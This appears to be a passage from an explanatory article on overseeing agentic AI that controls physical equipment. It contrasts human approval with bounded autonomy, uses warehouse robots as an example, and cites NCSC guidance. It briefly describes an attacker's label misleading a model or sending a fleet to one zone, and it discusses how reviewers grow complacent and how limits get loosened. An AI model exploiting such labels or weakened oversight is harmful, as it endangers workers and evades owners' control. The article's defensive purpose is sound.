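The NCSC considers an agent unready for use if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Owners can contain a model that only gives advice much more easily than one that controls equipment, and nobody yet fully understands how a language model reaches a decision.

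An advisory model can still mislead the person it advises. A dispatcher who has accepted 500 good suggestions may enter the next one without checking it. If a label causes an error in that suggestion, the machine's log will show a human decision, and the dispatcher may be blamed. The December guidance warns about the loss of manual skills, which would also make the dispatcher less able to notice a bad suggestion.

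The alternative to human approval is bounded autonomy, in which the model acts alone within limits that other equipment enforces. A speed limit remains equally effective throughout a shift, whereas a human reviewer can become less careful with fatigue. Bounded autonomy also suits machines that cannot wait for approval, such as a drone that runs its model on board and has lost contact with its operator.

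The main weakness of safety limits is that they cover only the harms somebody thought of. A robot moving slowly inside its permitted area can still block a fire door if the owner hasn't marked that spot as forbidden. Owners may also loosen limits over time, for example by raising a slow cart's speed limit to avoid production delays without recalculating its stopping distance.

For routine movements, bounded autonomy still seems the better choice. In the earlier example, approving all 300 movements took 25 minutes a shift. With one error in 1,000 movements, there would be about 0.3 trips to the wrong storage zone per shift. If each wasted five minutes, the total loss would be about a minute and a half per shift. Approval would then take far more time than it saved, even if the dispatcher caught every mistake.

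That calculation covers a model's ordinary mistakes. An attacker's label might send a whole fleet to zone B at once, so the owner also needs a cap on how many robots can go there, or an alarm when they start to gather.

The calculation also does not apply when one error could injure someone or ruin equipment. The model should only recommend changes to speed limits, geofences or a chemical process, and a person should decide whether to make them. That person should receive few enough requests to read each one. A tired person may still approve a dangerous change, so the physical limits must stay in place no matter who gives the command.
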